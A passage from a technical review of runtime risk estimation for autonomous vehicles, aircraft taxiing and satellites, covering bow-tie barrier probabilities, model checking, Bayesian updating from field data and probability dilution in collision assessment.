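The equation is only as accurate as the success probabilities in it. Hartsell's team estimated them in simulation, one threat at a time. For the learned controller, they ran 300 scenarios in which the only threat was a vehicle in the way, while weather and faults varied. The result of each run was whether the top event happened.

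For a condition with only a few possible values, such as a blurred left camera, they used Laplace's rule of succession. If the barrier failed in $k$ of the $n$ runs with that condition, then

$$P(\text{barrier works}\mid\text{condition}) = 1-\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Adding one failure and one success to the count prevents a small sample from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. A barrier that never failed in ten runs gets an estimated success probability of 92% rather than 100%, and one with no runs gets 50%. After 300 runs without a failure, the estimated failure probability is still 1 in 302, or 0.3%. Engineers who need a much smaller number will need many more runs or another kind of evidence, such as records from operation.

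The controller's success depended on seven quantities: a blur detector and an obstruction detector for each of three cameras, plus a monitor for unfamiliar scenes. The six yes-or-no detectors alone have 64 possible combinations, so 300 runs would have provided fewer than five per combination. The team instead estimated the effect of each quantity separately and combined the results. For $m$ conditions that are independent of each other, their formula reduces to

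$$P(b\mid s_1,\dots,s_m)=\frac{\prod_{j=1}^{m} P(b\mid s_j)}{P(b)^{m-1}}.$$

Suppose a barrier works 90% of the time overall, 80% of the time with a blurred camera and 70% of the time with a partly blocked one. With both problems at once, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 62%.

This shortcut saves a lot of simulation, but it can give wrong results in good conditions. If the same barrier works 99% of the time in dry weather and 99% of the time in daylight, the formula gives 109% for a dry day. The formula assumes that the conditions are independent both in general and among the cases in which the barrier works, and these figures cannot satisfy both assumptions. Software that uses it must at least cap the result at 100%, and engineers should check the most important combinations of conditions by simulating them directly.

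### Running cost and a damaged underwater vehicle

Once the success probabilities are available, ReSonAte only looks them up and multiplies them, which Hartsell and colleagues measured at 0.3 milliseconds. The monitors that supply its inputs require far more computation. The driving controller alone needed 0.024 s per cycle, and adding the monitors raised this to 0.217 s. The monitors also raised graphics memory use from 47% to 87%, mainly because of the neural network that detects unfamiliar scenes. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s travels about a meter in 0.2 s, so engineers would have to include this time in the reaction delay when they choose the look-ahead time.

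The team also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. An obstacle closer than 30 m counted as a threat, and one closer than 5 m as the top event. The barrier estimates came from 350 simulations with obstacles of different sizes and with thruster failures. In the reported example, the efficiency of one of the six thrusters fell to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle's contingency manager then redistributed the work among the thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15.

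A runtime probability is useful because it rises when something breaks and then indicates how much the mitigation action has helped. Hartsell and colleagues had not yet confirmed that 0.25 and 0.15 were the right values, and were still checking the underwater estimates against larger sets of simulations. For the car, the estimates rose and fell with the number of simulated collisions but were too high in the worst conditions.

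### Data and forecasts

Asaadi's network needs many images paired with the true offset, including images from near and beyond the limit, where a competent system spends little time. ReSonAte needs much less data, a few hundred runs for a barrier, because it uses less information from each run. But it depends on the hazard analysis, so the computed risk omits any threat missing from the diagram, however common that threat is.

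The network forecasts the next two seconds, which is useful when an aircraft is drifting toward the 2 m limit. ReSonAte calculates a rate for current conditions. Converting that rate into a 21% chance within the next minute assumes that the rain and the camera blur won't change, and Hartsell's team left forecasting to future work. A rate is more useful than a two-second position forecast for slower decisions, such as whether to continue a mission with a damaged thruster.

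Engineers can also combine the bow-tie with the network. The top event in Denney and Pai's bow-tie is a crossing of the permitted offset, and the network computes the probability of that event from live observations. In the three-zone example, that probability is 19%. If emergency braking prevents an excursion after 95% of crossings (another illustrative figure), the chance of an excursion is about 1%. The live estimate replaces everything to the left of the top event, and engineers use the bow-tie only for what comes after it.

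Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive a Bayesian network from a hazard analysis. The network gives a variance with its estimate, which indicates how uncertain the estimate is. ReSonAte produces a single number, and the prototype that Denney and Pai describe passes only average values through the bow-tie. A barrier that worked in 9 of 10 tests therefore has nearly the same effect on the result as one that worked in 900 of 1,000.

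### Errors that come together

Multiplying probabilities is correct only for events that are independent, and both methods multiply a great deal.

The position model could become overconfident because none of the links that Asaadi and colleagues describe connects the error on one image with the error on the next. Suppose the aircraft has a 20% chance of being beyond the limit, and an image arrives that is five times as likely if the aircraft is inside it. The chance of being beyond the limit falls to about 5%, and two more images of the same kind reduce it to 0.2%. But three images taken within a second may all contain the same shadow, in which case the second and third add almost no information. The transition table offers some protection because it spreads the probability out again at every step.

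In a bow-tie, the danger is that one cause disables several barriers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Take the two barriers that work 90% and 95% of the time. If they are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of encounters. Now suppose that in 2% of encounters a fault in a shared power supply disables both. Each barrier still has the same overall success rate, so tests of one barrier at a time would reveal nothing. To keep those rates, the barriers must fail in 8.2% and 3.1% of the other encounters. The chance that both fail is then

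$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.082 \times 0.031 \approx 2.2\%.$$

That is about 4.5 times the figure for independent barriers. At three threats per minute, it raises the collision rate from 0.015 to 0.067 per minute.

ReSonAte assumes independence only within a given state, so if a monitor detects the power fault, the fault can be part of the state. The computed rate is then about 0.0075 per minute when the power supply is healthy and 3 per minute when it is not. The average is still 0.067 per minute, but the software can now stop the vehicle in the few cases that account for nearly all the risk. Rain is a similar shared cause in the car example. It can degrade both the camera images and the radar, but the software receives the weather as an input. The remaining concern is shared causes that no monitor detects.

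Neural networks are especially prone to this. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks on simple image-recognition tasks and measured whether they made their mistakes on the same images. Even networks with separate training data, different designs and different starting values had errors with a correlation of about 0.6, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors always coincide. For two networks with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$,

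$$\Pr(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two networks are each wrong on 5% of images and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of images. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will be wrong on 3.1%, so the second network is right on less than half of the images that the first gets wrong.

A special training method reduced the correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, though the networks were still not independent. These were toy problems, and the correlation on a real runway could be higher or lower. But the result is a reason not to count two camera networks as two barriers without measuring how often they fail together.

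### Probabilistic model checking

A third method starts from a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each one to each of the others. Probabilistic model checking is the automated calculation, from such a chain, of the probability that a system will reach a bad state. Let $r_h(j)$ be the probability of being beyond the limit now or at some point in the next $h$ steps, starting from zone $j$. It is 1 if zone $j$ is already beyond the limit. For the other zones, $r_0(j)=0$ and

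$$r_h(j)=\sum_i T_{ji}\,r_{h-1}(i).$$

With the three-zone table and two steps, this gives 1.5% for an aircraft within 1 m of the line and 25% for one between 1 and 2 m. Weighting the values for all three zones by their current probabilities of 33%, 48% and 19% gives 31%. The earlier forecast gave only 24% because it covered aircraft beyond the limit after two steps and left out those that cross the limit and come back. The 31% figure is the relevant one for a property that must hold throughout a period. Engineers can also calculate and store the values of $r_h$ before the mission, so the system only has to compute the weighted sum at runtime.

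Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied model checking to TaxiNet. In their model, they replaced the camera and neural network with a table of how often the network had confused one position with another on 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network's estimate fell in the right class 67.5% of the time. They combined this table with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway. The calculation for 30 steps took less than 0.1 s on a laptop. They used it for analysis before deployment, but it would also be fast enough for a check during operation.

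They also modeled a runtime guard that examines the network's internal activity and rejects images on which an error is likely. About 82% of the images passed. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The computed chance of an abort was tiny because, with a rejection rate of 0.179, the chance of ten independent rejections in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. But rejections may not be independent. If a patch of glare lasts for a second, all ten images may fail for the same reason, and the system will abort much more often than the model predicts.

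The analysis also assumes that images in operation resemble those in the test set, and that the table is accurate. In 2,101 images with the aircraft turned to one side, the network never reported a turn to the other, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. Păsăreanu's team calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

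*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to allow for limited data, designed for use during operation. Its monitor tracks a hidden state from observations, much as the taxiing network does, and uses model checking to find the risk from each state. Each transition probability is a range instead of a single number, and the range is wide where there are few data. The monitor reports the highest risk that the ranges allow. In the three-zone example, if the data showed only that the chance of drifting from the middle zone to beyond the limit was between 5% and 35%, the monitor would report a 36% risk over the next step. With the same probabilities of being in each zone, the risk was 26% when that chance was set at 15%.

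The team tested this on problems such as an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, and two robots that must not collide. On one version of the robot problem, a monitor with single-number probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, usually by a little. The monitor with ranges almost always overestimated it. On a problem designed to contain very rare situations, the single-number monitor sometimes rated a high risk as low. On a model with about 2,000 states, a calculation took 20 milliseconds with ranges and 1.8 milliseconds with single numbers.

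The estimates are guaranteed to be cautious only if the model includes the right states and the ranges contain the true probabilities. When the researchers withheld some of the system's variables from the learning program, the ranges no longer prevented underestimates on one test problem, a version of snakes and ladders. The size of the model is also a limit, since the experiments on the largest landing problem, which has over 21,000 states, did not finish within 12 hours.

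### Getting the data, or doing without the states

*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) addresses ReSonAte's need for examples of things going wrong. It uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next scene, for instance by trying small changes to a scene that turned out to be dangerous. With its two methods, 83% and 92% of the simulated scenes were high-risk, compared with 56% to 71% for methods that ignore earlier results. Engineers therefore need fewer simulations to learn how barriers behave in bad conditions, but they cannot estimate the overall frequency of accidents from these scenes because the scenes are not typical. Part of the score that guides the search is ReSonAte's own risk estimate, so the search is less likely to try a type of scene that ReSonAte wrongly rates as safe.

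*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) replaces hand-made states, such as offset intervals, with learned ones. Its software learns to compress camera images into short lists of numbers, predicts how these will change, and estimates the chance that the vehicle will be safe a given number of frames later. A further step adjusts the estimates to match observed frequencies. This method is attractive when nobody can write down a good model of the system, but it needs a lot of training data. A simulated racing car needed 240,000 training samples, and for a small physical car the team spent five to ten hours labeling more than 10,000 images.

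This method also became less accurate when predicting further ahead. When the racing-car software had to answer either safe or unsafe, one of the best versions classed 18% of unsafe situations as safe at 60 frames ahead and 36% at 180 frames. Unfamiliar images were a bigger problem. The part that judges whether a predicted image shows a safe situation wrongly accepted 0.4% of unsafe images that resembled the training data, but 53% of those that had drifted away from it. A method that adapts this part during operation, without new labels, reduced the 53% to 7%. Adjustment made the probabilities much better calibrated, and Mao and colleagues conclude that a probability suits such systems better than a yes-or-no answer.

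*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues) describes test flights of an eight-motor NASA drone whose software reassessed, once a second, the risk of losing control. The software sorted the probability into four bands, with boundaries at 1%, 10% and 50%, and combined it with the harm that a crash would do to people below. It only recorded its recommendations in the first 61 flights, then carried them out in another 54 between July 2022 and October 2023, making the drone hover or start to land. The buildings and crowds were virtual. Instead of damaging the drone to raise the risk, the team assumed a strong wind and set the probability of losing control to at least the second-highest band. The flights therefore tested whether the software could act on a probability in time, but not whether the probability was right.

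## Updating the probability from field data

The accuracy of a runtime probability depends on the figures in the model, such as how often each threat occurs and how often each barrier works. Engineers first estimate these figures from tests. They can use field data to revise them between missions, in the outer loop.

Excursions are too rare to provide much useful data. Denney and Pai estimate about one in 62,500 taxi operations. A barrier that fails a quarter of the time provides useful data within a few dozen operations, and the bow-tie converts a change in its failure rate into a change in excursion risk.

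### Adding field results to test results

In Denney and Pai's example, whose numbers are hypothetical, one barrier switches the aircraft away from its learned perception when the camera cannot see the centerline. The switch worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. This suggests a success probability of 75%, but the true value $p$ could easily be 70% or 80%. A beta distribution describes how plausible each value is. Its density is proportional to

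$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1},$$

and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Denney and Pai set $\alpha$ to the number of successes, 24, and $\beta$ to the number of failures, 8. The mean is then 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.075.

Suppose that operation brings $y$ more successes and $x$ more failures. If the trials are independent and all have the same success probability, the probability of this result is proportional to $p^y(1-p)^x$. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier density by this term, which gives

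$$p^{\alpha+y-1}(1-p)^{\beta+x-1}.$$

The updated distribution is also a beta distribution, with $\alpha+y$ in place of $\alpha$ and $\beta+x$ in place of $\beta$. Engineers only need to add the new counts to the old ones. This is called beta-binomial updating. In the example, the barrier fails in 4 of the next 10 operations, so the new mean is (24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 0.714.

The field result alone was 60%, but the 32 tests outweigh the 10 operations. Counting them equally is reasonable only if a flight test is as informative as a real operation, which Denney and Pai expect the safety case to argue. If engineers gave each test half the weight of an operation, the mean would be 69%. Laplace's rule, which Hartsell's team used for its barriers, is the same update starting from $\alpha=\beta=1$.

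Ten operations also provide only weak evidence that the barrier has become worse. If it still worked 75% of the time, it would have a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten. Denney and Pai suggest an alarm limit of two failures in ten operations, but an unchanged barrier would exceed that limit 47% of the time.

### A higher risk in the same category

The four failures are also evidence of how often the threat occurs, because the barrier can fail only when the aircraft needs it. Denney and Pai had estimated the probability of hidden markings at 5% and gave that estimate the same weight as 10 cases in 200 taxis. Adding four cases in ten taxis raises it to 14/210, or 6.7%. Revising both the threat and barrier probabilities raises the probability of an excursion from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000.

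The risk ratio is the current estimate divided by the approved baseline, here 2.39/1.60 = 1.49. Most of the increase comes from the threat, which has become 1.33 times as likely, while the barrier's failure probability has grown by a factor of 1.14. The official risk category stays the same because aviation authorities sort risks into a grid of five probability classes and five severity classes, which are so wide that a risk can increase by 49% without changing category. Denney and Pai therefore propose fitting a line to successive risk ratios, so that engineers notice an upward trend before the category changes.

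The example counts the six operations without a failure inconsistently, as successes of the barrier but not as occasions when the markings were hidden. If the markings were visible in those six, the barrier was not needed in them and failed all four times it was needed, which lowers its mean to 67%. If the markings were hidden in all ten operations, the probability of hidden markings rises to 9.5% instead of 6.7%. Either correction gives a higher excursion risk, so operators need to record every time the aircraft needed a barrier, including when the barrier worked.

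### Practical drift

The operator in this example let the learned perception stay in control until the aircraft was further off the line, to shorten the time aircraft spend on the runway. The barrier had therefore not simply worn out. Denney and Pai insist that engineers keep counting failures against the original requirement. Under the relaxed requirement, some of the four failures would no longer be recorded, even though the aircraft's behavior had not changed.

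Next, the operator permits larger deviations from the centerline, so emergency braking starts later and works about 96% of the time. The excursion probability is now about 2.4 in 10,000, which is 15 times the baseline and above the target level of safety, even though a 96% success rate may still sound high to the people running the airport. Because braking is the last barrier, the excursion risk is proportional to the probability that braking fails. That probability rose from about 0.4% in the previous step to about 4%, so the excursion risk rose tenfold.

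This is practical drift, in which operators gradually loosen safeguards for sensible reasons and see nothing bad happen. Even when the probability of an excursion is 2.4 in 10,000 per taxi, the chance of completing 1,000 taxis without one is 79%, so operators can learn very little from a clean record. Denney and Pai compare practical drift to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which usually ends well but is riskier. They distinguish it from drift in the environment, such as more frequent rain, which engineers would detect as a change in the threat probabilities.

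### One failure rate for many conditions

Beta-binomial updating assumes that every trial has the same probability of success. A camera network performs worse in some conditions, so a success rate pooled across conditions can be far too high for fog. The distribution around that rate also becomes very narrow as the number of trials grows, even if hardly any of them took place in fog. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, similarly argues that a whole vehicle's probability of catastrophic failure per mile changes with driving conditions.

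*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate success probability for each situation. Engineers choose a few conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day, and treat each combination of values as a situation. Three conditions with two values each give eight situations. For the taxiing aircraft, one situation might be dim light where another runway crosses. New evidence changes the probabilities only for situations in which it may have arisen.

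The records use subjective logic, a notation that divides an opinion about a statement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After $r$ successes and $s$ failures,

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

The constant $W$, usually 2, sets how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. Engineers obtain a single probability, $b+au$, by adding part of the uncertainty to the belief, where $a$ is the probability they would assume without any data, usually 0.5. The barrier with 24 successes and 8 failures has a belief of 0.71, a disbelief of 0.24 and an uncertainty of 0.06, so its expected success probability is 0.735. Laplace's rule gives the same result because every such opinion corresponds to a beta distribution. The notation keeps a shortage of data visible when engineers combine many opinions, although it adds no information.

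Sometimes the software cannot determine which situation it is in. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to good light and 20% to fog, and the detector then misses a person. Herd's team adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for good light and 0.2 to the record for fog. This simple rule ignores that the miss is evidence about the conditions. If the detector misses 1% of people in good light and 50% in fog (illustrative figures), Bayes' rule gives a 93% probability that the miss happened in fog. The simple rule still assigns 80% of the miss to good light, which makes fog look safer than it is.

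For an overall figure, the method weights each situation's success probability by how often the situation occurs:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\sum_i \Pr(\text{situation } i)\,\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{situation } i).$$

The situation probabilities come from multiplying separate opinions about rain, wind and other conditions, which treats the conditions as independent. Rain and wind often occur together, so the calculation can underestimate how often the aircraft encounters both.

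### Tests on an object detector

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged to those rates. They then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes with weather labels. These are some of the results for detecting people.

| Conditions | Detected | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
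|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled rate barely reflects the poor result in fog because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in those conditions. The 25% is a rough estimate because it is based on so few people, some of whom may have been in the same image. Even so, the detector is very unlikely to be as good in fog as the pooled rate suggests. Herd's team recommends restricting the system in such conditions or collecting more data there first.

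The weighted overall figure was also 65.3%, since its weights came from the same images, but its uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled estimate, and 15 to 25 times for bicycles, cars and trucks. The weighting is more useful when conditions change. If 10% of the people in a place appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, and the rest in conditions with the pooled detection rate, the overall rate would be about 61%.

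The researchers also varied the assumed starting probability $a$. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 left the clear-day estimate at 65.0% but moved the foggy one from 21.7% to 28.3%. In another test, they moved some clear-day results into the records for bad weather, as a faulty weather classifier might, and concluded that moderate errors do not change which situations look riskiest. Even if the ranking holds, the probabilities can change a great deal, especially for the rarest situations, which most need separate records and are the easiest to contaminate. By the researchers' formulas, moving just 1% of the clear-day results into the foggy record would raise the foggy estimate from 25% to about 51% and reduce its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03.

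Finer divisions make this worse. Ten conditions with three values each would produce 59,049 situations, most of which would have no data. The method also gives old results the same weight as new ones and treats missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing one directly ahead.

### A faster penalty for violations

Ordinary updating reacts slowly to new data once a lot has accumulated. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) addresses this problem for the claims in a written safety argument. Its example is a detector of traffic cones in construction zones, which found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in tests before deployment. In a driving simulator, a monitor then examined ten frames at a time and recorded a violation for every frame in which the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones.

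After each group of ten frames, the software adds the new evidence to the opinion about the claim. If there were violations, a second step moves some of the belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. For example, if two of the ten frames are violations, adding the counts alone keeps the belief near 0.96. The opinion about these ten frames has a disbelief of 2/12. If the second step moves that share of the belief to disbelief, the belief falls to about 0.80. Frames without violations then gradually raise it again.

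Herd and Heinemann state that this is not a Bayesian update. The 0.80 is a warning level, not an estimate that the network detects 80% of cones, so engineers shouldn't use it as a barrier's success probability in a bow-tie. The monitor also requires the true number of cones, which a simulator supplies but a vehicle on the road would have to get from another source. The method treats successive groups of frames as independent, although one badly placed row of cones can cause violations in several groups.

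### When there are almost no failures

The main objection to all these updates is that the result depends heavily on the starting distribution when there are no failures in the data. With 12 failures in 42 trials, the data largely determine the result. But after 1,000 taxis without an excursion, a starting distribution with $\alpha=\beta=1$ for the excursion probability gives an average of about 1 in 1,000, while one with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=1$ gives about 1 in 100,000. Few engineers could justify either choice in detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that a mathematically convenient distribution adds assumptions nobody has defended, and that these can make the result dangerously optimistic.

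Denney and Pai accept that the concern is legitimate. They see the risk ratio as a partial answer, since an error that multiplies both the baseline and the current estimate by the same factor cancels out. But the ratio cannot be used to judge whether the baseline was acceptable.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a fuller answer. Engineers state only the beliefs they can support, such as 90% confidence that the excursion probability per taxi, $q$, is at most 1 in a million. Infinitely many starting distributions fit that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim they want to make, such as that $q$ is at most 1 in 10,000.

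Call the 90% confidence $\theta$, the design goal of 1 in a million $g$, and the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000 $c$. With no excursions in the record, the least favorable distribution has only two points. It places the whole 90% exactly at $g$, because among the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean record least likely. It places the remaining 10% just above $c$, because among the rates that break the claim, this one makes a clean record most likely. The good possibilities thus get as little credit as they can from the evidence, and the bad ones as much as they can. After $n$ taxis without an excursion, Bayes' rule gives

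$$\Pr(q\le c\mid \text{clean record})\ \ge\ \frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n+(1-\theta)(1-c)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues prove that no distribution consistent with the stated beliefs gives a lower confidence. They first show that any such distribution can be replaced by three points: one at or below the goal, one between the goal and the claim, and one beyond the claim. Moving the middle point's weight beyond the claim then always reduces the confidence.

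In the illustrative example, confidence in the claim rises from 90% to 94% after 5,000 failure-free taxis and to 96% after 10,000. An engineer who began with 10% confidence in the design goal would have 23% after 10,000, so the number of failure-free trials needed to support a claim depends heavily on the initial belief. That belief needs its own evidence, such as the verification of a simple braking system or the record of similar designs. Failure-free operation cannot support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the stated beliefs include nothing about lower failure rates.

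A failure sharply reduces the confidence this method gives. Engineers also set a floor, the lowest rate they consider physically possible. Suppose the floor is 1 in a billion and one excursion occurs among the 10,000 taxis. The least favorable distribution then places the 90% at the floor, where an excursion is almost impossible, and confidence in the claim falls to about 0.02%. Engineers don't have to believe this distribution is realistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that it represents the most pessimistic interpretation of the evidence that the engineers' stated beliefs allow. To get a less severe result, the engineers must justify more detailed beliefs.

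### The limits of a worst case

The guarantee applies only to the question for which engineers derived the worst case. The distribution that minimizes confidence in a limit is generally not the one that maximizes the average failure rate. Zhao's team shows that using one in place of the other gives overly optimistic results.

The updated probability also depends on how much detail the records contain. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the records show only that one failure occurred, further failure-free operation can restore the lost confidence. If they also show which type it was, and engineers have a lower limit on the probability of failure only for the two types combined, no amount of failure-free operation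 can restore it. This is because the worst case then includes a good monitor that makes only the other type of error, which the observed failure rules out. When the types are unknown, the paper recommends calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two types and using the lowest result. It also cites a comparison by Popov in which a conservative analysis that ignored operating modes was sometimes more optimistic than an ordinary one that included them.

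Repeated conditions cause a similar problem. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. In the 2026 paper's analysis of this problem, confidence first rises as the failure-free record grows, then falls toward zero. A very long run without failures can be a sign that the system has been operating in easy conditions, as when an aircraft completes thousands of taxis in clear weather.

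After a software update, engineers can add the old version's record to the new version's only if they are certain that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues found that, if there is even a little doubt, a longer clean record for the old version can eventually weaken the case for the new one. The worst case consistent with such a long record is that the old version was almost perfect, which leaves room for the new one to be worse.

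## When a low risk figure reflects poor information

A computed risk can be low because good data show that the system is safe, or because the data are too poor to tell. A contingency manager that only compares the risk with a trigger threshold treats both cases alike. The problem is clearest in satellite collision avoidance, where researchers have discussed it since the early 2000s under the name "probability dilution". As the position data get worse, the computed probability of a collision eventually falls.

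### The collision probability

Tracking stations follow satellites and pieces of debris, and software predicts when two of them will pass close to each other. The predicted positions are usually uncertain by hundreds of meters, although the objects may be only a few meters across. Most encounters are so fast that both paths are nearly straight, so analysts can work in the plane perpendicular to the relative motion. The second object passes the first at a single point in that plane. The objects collide if this point is less than $R$ from the first object, where $R$ is the sum of their radii.

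Let $D$ be the estimated miss distance and $S$ the standard deviation of the error in each direction of the plane. (Operational software allows the two directions to differ.) The collision probability is the share of a bell-shaped distribution, centered on the estimated point, that falls inside a disk of radius $R$ around the first object. When $S$ is several times $R$, the height of the distribution hardly varies across the disk, so the probability is roughly that height times the disk's area:

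$$P_c \approx \pi R^2\times\frac{1}{2\pi S^2}\,e^{-D^2/2S^2}=\frac{R^2}{2S^2}\,e^{-D^2/2S^2}.$$

If the estimated miss distance is $5R$, the exact probabilities are as follows.

| Uncertainty $S$ | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| $1.6R$ | 0.2% |
| $3.5R$ | 1.5% |
| $20R$ | 0.12% |
| $160R$ | 0.002% |

As uncertainty grows, the probability first rises because the estimated miss becomes less reliable. It peaks at about $S=D/\sqrt2$, then falls because the distribution spreads so widely that less and less of it covers the disk.

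The effect is most striking when the data predict a direct hit. With $D=0$, the exact probability is

$$P_c = 1-e^{-R^2/2S^2}.$$

Operators typically maneuver when the probability reaches 1 in 10,000, according to *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019). Setting $P_c$ to that value and solving for $S$ gives about $71R$. If the uncertainty is larger than this, even an estimate that puts the two objects in exactly the same place can't trigger a maneuver. For a combined radius of 5 m, the limit is about 350 m.

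A lower threshold raises the limit but doesn't remove it. At a threshold of 3 in 10 million, the limit is about $1{,}290R$, or 6.5 km for the same two objects. This threshold is 333 times lower, but the limit is only 18 times higher because it varies with the inverse square root of the threshold.

### How many collisions go undetected

The threshold starts missing collisions well before that limit. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, calculated how often the computed collision probability would exceed 4.4 in 10,000 when a head-on collision was approaching. NASA's conjunction analysts treated an encounter at that level as high-risk. The probability would exceed it 91.2% of the time with $S=10R$, 64.8% with $S=20R$, and never with $S$ above about $34R$. For a combined radius of 5 m, $34R$ is an uncertainty of 170 m, and uncertainties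 can reach kilometers when analysts look more than a week ahead.

A short calculation reproduces these figures. If the objects are really going to meet head-on, the estimated distance $D$ comes entirely from measurement error, and $e^{-D^2/2S^2}$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The collision probability exceeds a threshold $T$ only if that value is greater than $2TS^2/R^2$. Therefore

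$$\Pr(\text{detection}\mid\text{direct hit})\approx 1-\frac{2TS^2}{R^2},$$

or zero if this is negative. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, applied this approximation to the uncertainties recorded for three satellites from 2021 to 2024. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a decision one day ahead, operators would detect an average of 71% of collisions with tracked objects for the Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA 20, and only 39% for the Fermi space telescope. So the same threshold protects some satellites much better than others.

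### Chance and ignorance

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose two satellites will collide unless one changes course, and one of them is tumbling, so it can only fire its thruster in a random direction. More variation in the strength of its push really does make a collision less likely. This variation is called aleatory uncertainty because it comes from chance in the motion itself.

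Now suppose that nobody fires a thruster and analysts recompute the same two orbits from worse measurements. The spread grows just as much, but the satellites are still going to collide. This spread reflects a lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. The formula for $P_c$ is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the number alone which kind of spread made it small.

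When poor data reduce the probability of a collision, they raise the probability of no collision by the same amount, because the two add up to one. An analyst who knows almost nothing therefore gets a number that looks like strong evidence of safety. With $S=10R$, the computed probability of no collision is at least 99.5%, regardless of the measurements.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch's team proved that this can happen with practically any method that turns data into a probability distribution over an unknown, fixed quantity. For any confidence level below 100% and any frequency below 100%, there is some false statement to which the method will assign at least that much confidence at least that often.

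In symbols, let $\theta$ be the true value, $X$ the data, and $\mathrm{Bel}_X(A)$ the probability that the method assigns to the statement that the true value lies in the set $A$. For every $\theta$, and every $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ such that

$$\theta\notin A\quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\nolimits_{X\mid\theta}\bigl(\mathrm{Bel}_X(A)\ge 1-\alpha\bigr)\ge p.$$

The proof assumes that the distribution is continuous and that its peak has a finite height, which depends on the data. Let $\eta$ be a height that the peak stays below with probability at least $p$, and let $B$ be a region around the true value with volume $\alpha/\eta$. Whenever the peak is below $\eta$, the probability inside $B$ is at most $\eta\times\alpha/\eta=\alpha$, so the region outside $B$ has probability at least $1-\alpha$ even though it does not contain the true value.

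For satellites about to collide, the disk of radius $R$ is such a region. Its area is $\pi R^2$ and the probability density peaks at $1/(2\pi S^2)$, so the disk's probability is at most $R^2/(2S^2)$. The theorem matters here because the small region used in its proof is also the one that operators care about.

### Acting when the uncertainty regions overlap

As a remedy, Balch and colleagues propose asking whether the data rule out a collision, rather than how probable one is. Analysts draw an ellipsoid around each predicted position, large enough to contain the true position in a known share of cases. If the errors are bell-shaped, unbiased and of known size, an ellipsoid that extends to four standard deviations contains the true position 99.9% of the time. Operators act whenever the two ellipsoids come within $R$ of each other.

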